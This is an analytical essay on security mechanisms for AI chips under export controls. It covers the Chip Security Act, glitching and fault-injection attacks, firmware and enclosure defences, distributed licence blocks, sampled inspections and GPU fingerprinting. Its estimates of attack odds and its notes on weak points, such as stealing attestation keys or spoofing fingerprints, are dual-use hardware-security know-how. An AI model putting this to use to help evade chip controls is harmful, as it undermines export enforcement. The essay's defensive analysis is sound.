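Ansari calls it economically implausible to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, even for very capable attackers. That depends on how long each chip takes. If editing one took a full day on an ion-beam machine, 27 machines could edit 10,000 chips in about a year. At $5 million each, the machines would cost $135 million, or $13,500 per chip, before wages and losses. Most smugglers couldn't afford that, but it is well within a billion-dollar budget. If each chip took a month instead, the machines alone would cost about $400,000 per chip, and Ansari would be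 right.

Rohlf's demand for near perfection seems right for flaws that every chip shares, where one mistake can reduce the extra cost almost to zero. It seems too strict for attacks that an owner has to repeat on each chip, because an imperfect defence can still work if each success takes a long time or the attempts are likely to ruin the chip. The formula leaves out another of Rohlf's points, that an adversary will take the easiest route to computing power, so a HEM achieves little if equally powerful chips without one are available.

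### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of chip security. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version. Huizenga's 2026 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would add chip security provisions to the House's annual defence bill, beginning with an assessment of possible mechanisms.

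Congressional leaders have since agreed to include the Act and two other export-control measures in the final defence bill. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The final text was not yet public on 4 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

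The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would require much less than RAND or CNAS had in mind. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps verify whether anyone has diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware, a physical measure or periodic audits at the customer's site. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes location signals from the chip as the toughest of these options.

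The first requirement covers only techniques feasible on the day the Act becomes law, which in practice means chips with today's physical security. Commerce may later require enhanced mechanisms, but Rehman calculates that these could take up to four years after enactment, or until about the end of 2030. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* notes that the bill as introduced in 2025 already left tamper detection for Commerce to study and perhaps require later.

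The committee's text requires tampering to be reported but does not require chips to resist it. Commerce must write a rule requiring notice when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence that somebody tried to disable, spoof or circumvent the mechanism. A chip that stops responding would trigger a report, but one whose stolen key is used to keep sending a plausible location would not. On-site audits are the least technical option and the least exposed to glitching, provided that inspectors count the actual chips. Rehman objects that the bill does not require surprise visits, so an owner could prepare for the auditors.

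Nvidia's public position has shifted. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September the two companies were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the defence bill's chip export provisions. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could implement the tracking. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

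At the end of November, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for government audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Days later, chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He added in written testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

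Fleet Intelligence's first users are fairly cooperative. A cloud provider that depends on Nvidia for its next order has a strong reason not to glitch its chips, so it is close to CNAS's minimally adversarial setting. A provider that secretly resold its chips would have to make the missing ones appear to report from the expected location. If the tool relies on keys inside the chips, the provider could do this by stealing the keys before shipping the chips.

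## What would make an AI chip resistant to glitching?

Engineers have defended chips against glitches for decades, mostly in smartcards and bank equipment. Some defences are in the firmware, others in the circuits that run it, and the most expensive is a sealed case around the whole device. None of these stops every attack, so designers usually combine them.

### Firmware that expects faults

The cheapest defence is to repeat every important check. Suppose a glitch defeats a licence check once in 1,000 tries. If the firmware checks twice and the two checks fail independently, the attacker succeeds once in a million tries. At five seconds a try, the average wait rises from 83 minutes to 58 days. A patient owner might accept a 58-day wait, because a data-centre chip can run for months between restarts. A third independent check would raise the wait to nearly 160 years.

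Real checks are rarely so independent. If the firmware computes the answer once and then reads it twice, a single fault in the stored answer defeats both readings. Repetition also protects only the steps the programmer thought to repeat, and the RP2350's unprotected restart function shows how easily a programmer can miss one.

Random delays make a glitch harder to time. If the security check can fall on any of 1,000 clock cycles and the attacker has to hit the right one, the success rate drops by a factor of 1,000. On a chip running at a billion cycles a second, this adds a delay of at most a microsecond. But the delay helps little if an attacker can tell from the chip's power use when the check happens.

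Firmware can also store values so that errors leave the chip locked. If a single bit records whether a licence is valid, one flipped bit is enough to unlock the chip. If "valid" is one particular 32-bit pattern and every other pattern means "invalid", a random error would produce the right pattern about one time in four billion.

A chip is also harder to attack if it records each attempt before acting on it. Early smartcards received the voltage for writing to permanent memory through a separate contact. Anderson's textbook recounts that cardholders covered this contact with tape to stop the card from reducing their credit, which gave some payphone cards unlimited calls. Manufacturers moved the voltage source inside the chip, but a laser could destroy it there. Anderson therefore advises programmers to deduct a PIN attempt, confirm the deduction, and only then check the PIN, restoring the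 attempt if the PIN is correct. An AI chip could similarly record and confirm each start-up before continuing, so that an attacker could not escape a retry limit by interrupting the count.

### Detectors, regulators and duplicate processors

A glitch detector monitors the supply voltage or the clock and resets the chip when the reading is abnormal. Making the detector more sensitive catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. Smartcard makers ran into this problem because cheap card readers supplied an erratic clock signal at power-up, and they eventually built the clock into the card. Choosing the right sensitivity is probably harder on an AI chip, because its supply voltage dips when many of its circuits start working at once. Detectors can also miss very local disturbances, as the RP2350's did with electromagnetic pulses.

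A voltage regulator on the chip smooths the power supply before it reaches sensitive circuits, which weakens any glitch sent in from outside. Regulating a whole AI chip this way would be difficult because the chip draws so much current. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the heat from Nvidia's B200 at up to 1,200 watts, which at around one volt implies more than 1,000 amperes. The root of trust needs only a tiny share of that current, so a designer could give it its own regulator and clock. That would block the cheapest attacks but not electromagnetic pulses or lasers.

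Another option is to run the same instructions on several processors and compare the results, a technique that safety engineers call lock-step. Petrie and Aarne suggest three processors from different manufacturers, with a two-to-one vote to settle disagreements. Suppose a glitch has a 1% chance of producing the same wrong answer in each processor, independently. The wrong answer would then win the vote about once in 3,400 tries. Requiring all three to agree would cut that to once in a million, but a single faulty processor could then stop the chip.

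Three identical processors that vote on an answer might all fail together if they share a power supply. Processors from different manufacturers are more likely to fail independently, since a dip in voltage is less likely to cause the same error in different circuits. The circuit that compares their answers also needs protection, because a fault there could make the vote irrelevant.

The evidence for all these defences comes mainly from small, low-power chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that nobody has tested them extensively on AI chips, which run hotter and combine several pieces of silicon in one package. Researchers who cannot get a chip designer's help could start with reprogrammable chips.

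### A sealed enclosure

The best-known tamper-respondent enclosure belongs to the IBM 4758, which protected banks' cryptographic keys in the early 2000s. The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach Level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices. Aluminium shielding surrounded the electronics, and a plastic sheet containing four overlapping zigzag conductors surrounded the shielding. IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material to make the conductors hard for an attacker to find. Cutting a conductor would make the device erase its keys.

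Anderson and his students spent five years attacking the 4758 and never found a way through its hardware. But he and Mike Bond discovered that a programmer with access to the host computer could send the banking software a series of commands that made it leak PINs or keys. An enclosure around an AI chip would likewise not protect badly designed licensing software from this kind of attack.

A FIPS 140 rating below Level 4 indicates much less security than it may seem to. IBM's engineers had proposed six levels, and the standard adopted the first three and the sixth, which became Level 4. Anderson says experts could often break Level 3 devices easily. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the top rating, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. They still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

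One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put an AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. In its strongest form, all data and instructions entering the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor's part of the system, so the guarantee processor could check what the AI chip is doing, stop work that breaks the rules, and sign a report without revealing the owner's model. An agreed group of governments or other parties could update the rules, and outsiders could inspect the guarantee processor's open-source design.

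A sealed enclosure would make it harder to bring a coil or laser near the chip, but the chip still needs power from outside. Any filters, regulators and glitch detectors for that supply therefore belong inside the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne also want sensors for lasers, radiation and rapid temperature changes, with a battery to keep them working when the main power is off.

These sensors may be too slow to stop a glitch. Petrie and Aarne put the response time of active sensing at around a millisecond, during which a chip running at a billion cycles a second completes a million. But a late response can still penalize failed attempts. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of working unnoticed and a 10% chance of setting off a detector that permanently disables the chip. The attacker would lose about 100 chips for every success, or $4 million at $40,000 a chip. This mediocre detector would make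 a very cheap attack expensive, provided the attacker could not disable the response first.

The tamper response could discharge capacitors into vital circuits, set thousands of antifuses (one-way electronic switches), or ignite a thin layer of reactive material on the chip. Capacitors are easier to add to an existing design than antifuses, which have to be part of the chip from the start. If the aim is only to verify past behaviour, Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure would be enough.

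### Heat, repair and false alarms

AI chips produce much more heat than bank security devices. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calculates that passing 700 watts from one large chip through two centimetres of copper would make the inside about 42°C hotter than the outside. Other designs would let air through metal foam, with radio sensors monitoring the foam's shape, or keep cooling liquid in a sealed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

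Repairs are a problem because every authorised opening of the enclosure is a chance to tamper with it. If each enclosure held one AI chip, an operator could replace the whole unit instead of opening it, much as operators replace faulty chips now. A larger enclosure would be quicker to design and could hold spare chips, but a single breach would expose every chip inside.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have 100 shutdowns a year, or about two a week. That is not many by the standards of AI training. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 chips. If each false alarm destroyed a chip, the lost chips would cost $4 million a year, or 0.1% of what the cluster's chips cost.

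False alarms that average two a week could still come many at once, which would be worse. Anderson lists vibration, electromagnetic interference and power disturbances as causes of false alarms, and a power disturbance can affect a whole building. Someone might also cause a power disturbance deliberately to destroy a rival's cluster. Transport is another risk, because aircraft holds can reach −40°C and some devices destroy themselves when frozen. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that arrived dead. Petrie and colleagues treat the false-alarm rate as something developers still have to test and reduce.

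### Thousands of locks in one chip

Petrie's 2025 design would spread up to 10,000 security blocks through an AI chip instead of relying on one well-protected processor. Each block would control a small but essential function, such as a switch that routes data left or right. The block generates a random number and sends it through the chip's owner to the regulator, which returns a licence signed for that number. As in Petrie's firmware design, a valid licence adds to an allowance of work, but here each block has its own allowance and stops only its part of the chip when that allowance runs out.

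Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, and take up about the same share of its area.

Petrie argues that an attacker would have to glitch thousands of physically separate circuit blocks. The protection this gives depends on whether the blocks fail independently and whether a block stays open after a glitch opens it. The table is for a chip with 1,000 blocks, each with a 1% chance of being opened.

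| Assumption | Average number of tries | Time at five seconds a try |
|---|---|---|
| All blocks must fail independently in the same try | 10^2000 | Effectively forever |
| Opened blocks stay open, and each try reaches one block | 100,000 | 6 days |
| Opened blocks stay open, and each try reaches every block independently | About 750 | About an hour |
| One disturbance opens all the blocks together, 1% of the time | 100 | About 8 minutes |

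The first row is the most favourable to the design. It barely changes if the attacker needs only a majority of the blocks, as Petrie suggests, because the odds of opening half of them would still be about 1 in 10^700. But the first row applies only if every success is lost before the next try, and in Petrie's design it might not be. A block's allowance falls only when the block does work, so the first blocks to open could stay open while the attacker continued with the rest.

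The allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, so an attacker would have to avoid crashes that require a power cycle, and glitches often crash chips. If one try in 100 forced a power cycle, the chance of getting through 750 tries without one would be about 1 in 1,900. This reset is a strength of the design, although it depends on how the chip recovers from errors. Making the allowance expire after a set time, as well as after a set amount of work, would strengthen the design further.

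The last row is the most worrying because blocks with the same circuit and the same power supply may have the same weak moment. A dip in that supply could then affect many of them together, and multiplying their separate odds would be meaningless. Petrie gives three answers to this:

- Blocks would make their critical checks at random times. If each block used one of 1,000 possible moments, a brief disturbance would catch only about one of the 1,000 blocks at the right moment. The 750 tries in the third row would become about 750,000, or 43 days of work.
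- Glitch detectors in the blocks would reset the allowance. If a detector caught half of all glitches, open blocks would close much faster than new ones opened, and only about 2% would be open at any time.
- The chip would contain several designs of block, with different layouts and different cryptography, so that one weakness would not open them all.

Using a variety of blocks also introduces new weaknesses. One alternative block avoids random numbers by recording each used licence in antifuses, but writing to them requires a high-voltage source outside the block. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker might disable this source, which is the same weakness that payphone cards had.

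Ansari doubts that a block of 40,000 transistors has room for glitch detectors and protection against side-channel attacks, given how much space these defences take up in smartcards and payment terminals. By Petrie's own figures, the signature circuit alone needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors, which leaves only about 4,000 for everything else.

The budget could grow, however, since 10,000 blocks three times as large would still take up only 1.5% of an H100's transistors. The main design also needs less side-channel protection than Ansari implies, because its blocks hold only a public key and no secrets. The extra design work and the risk of faulty blocks stopping legitimate users are probably bigger obstacles than space. Ansari's point that the blocks have no protective boundary is more convincing, though a manufacturer could also put the whole chip in an enclosure.

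### Inspecting a sample

Where inspectors can visit, tamper-evident hardware lets them check a small sample instead of every chip. If an owner has altered 1% of a large fleet, the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips include at least one altered chip is:

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95, or 95%

The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends mainly on the share that have been altered, however large the fleet is. If 10% were altered, a random sample of 29 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, but if only 0.1% were altered, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. They would need about twice as many if they recognised only half of the altered chips they examined.

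The calculation assumes that tampering leaves a trace, but many glitches leave none. An attack that must be repeated at every start-up is easier to catch, because the owner needs to keep equipment in or near the server, where unannounced inspectors might find it. Inspections could therefore deter a large-scale bypass of licence checks but miss the theft of attestation keys, which takes only one successful glitch per chip.

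Owners could also hide altered chips by reporting them lost, so inspectors have to account for missing chips as well as examine the ones they see. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining seals with continuous video, as nuclear inspectors do. They acknowledge that people have defeated some older seals, but think it would be hard to do so across much of a data centre without being detected. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to AI data centres would take two to ten person-years.

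### Identifying a chip without a key

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes a way to make stolen keys useless for location checks. A program can measure the tiny manufacturing differences that affect how each chip behaves. In the paper's test, the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it forms the fingerprint. The verifier sends a number that changes the race each time, so an owner cannot simply replay an old answer.

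The researchers tested 24 Nvidia H200 chips, running the program ten times on each chip with each of two starting numbers, for 480 runs. They used most of the runs as reference fingerprints and tried to match the rest to them. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

Telling hundreds of thousands of chips apart is much harder than telling 24 apart, and Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints stay stable as chips age, change temperature or move between buildings. Timing is also a problem, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds and an owner who made it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds. In that time a signal could travel an extra 4,350 kilometres each way, so the chip could be on another continent.

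An owner might also learn to simulate a chip's fingerprint. Anderson describes researchers using machine learning to model physical unclonable functions, which likewise depend on manufacturing differences. He also warns that a thief who stole the manufacturer's stored answers would not need the chip. As a defense, Tee and Happel propose developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve. Their method is a promising second check on a chip's identity, but their test of it was far too small to justify relying on the method alone.

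### What a certificate would cover

Existing certification covers fault injection, though mostly for small security devices. Anderson reports that laser fault attacks have become a standard part of smartcard security testing. The current US standard, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from the international standard ISO 19790. At Level 4, ISO 19790 requires protection against fault injection and an enclosure that responds to tampering. At Level 3, a device has to cope safely with abnormal voltages and temperatures, which is a weaker requirement than withstanding a carefully timed glitch.

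A certificate applies to a particular design within a defined boundary. If that boundary contained only the guarantee processor, the certificate would not be evidence that the AI chip beside it could resist glitching by its owner. Critics of FIPS 140 also complained that it did not cover attacks through software commands, the kind that defeated the 4758.

O'Gara and colleagues propose extending the top FIPS levels with requirements for high-performance AI hardware. A regulator would still learn little from a pass or fail about what an owner with thousands of chips could do. In a more useful test, the laboratory would have several months and many chips it could destroy, and would then report how much time and money it needed to break the next one.
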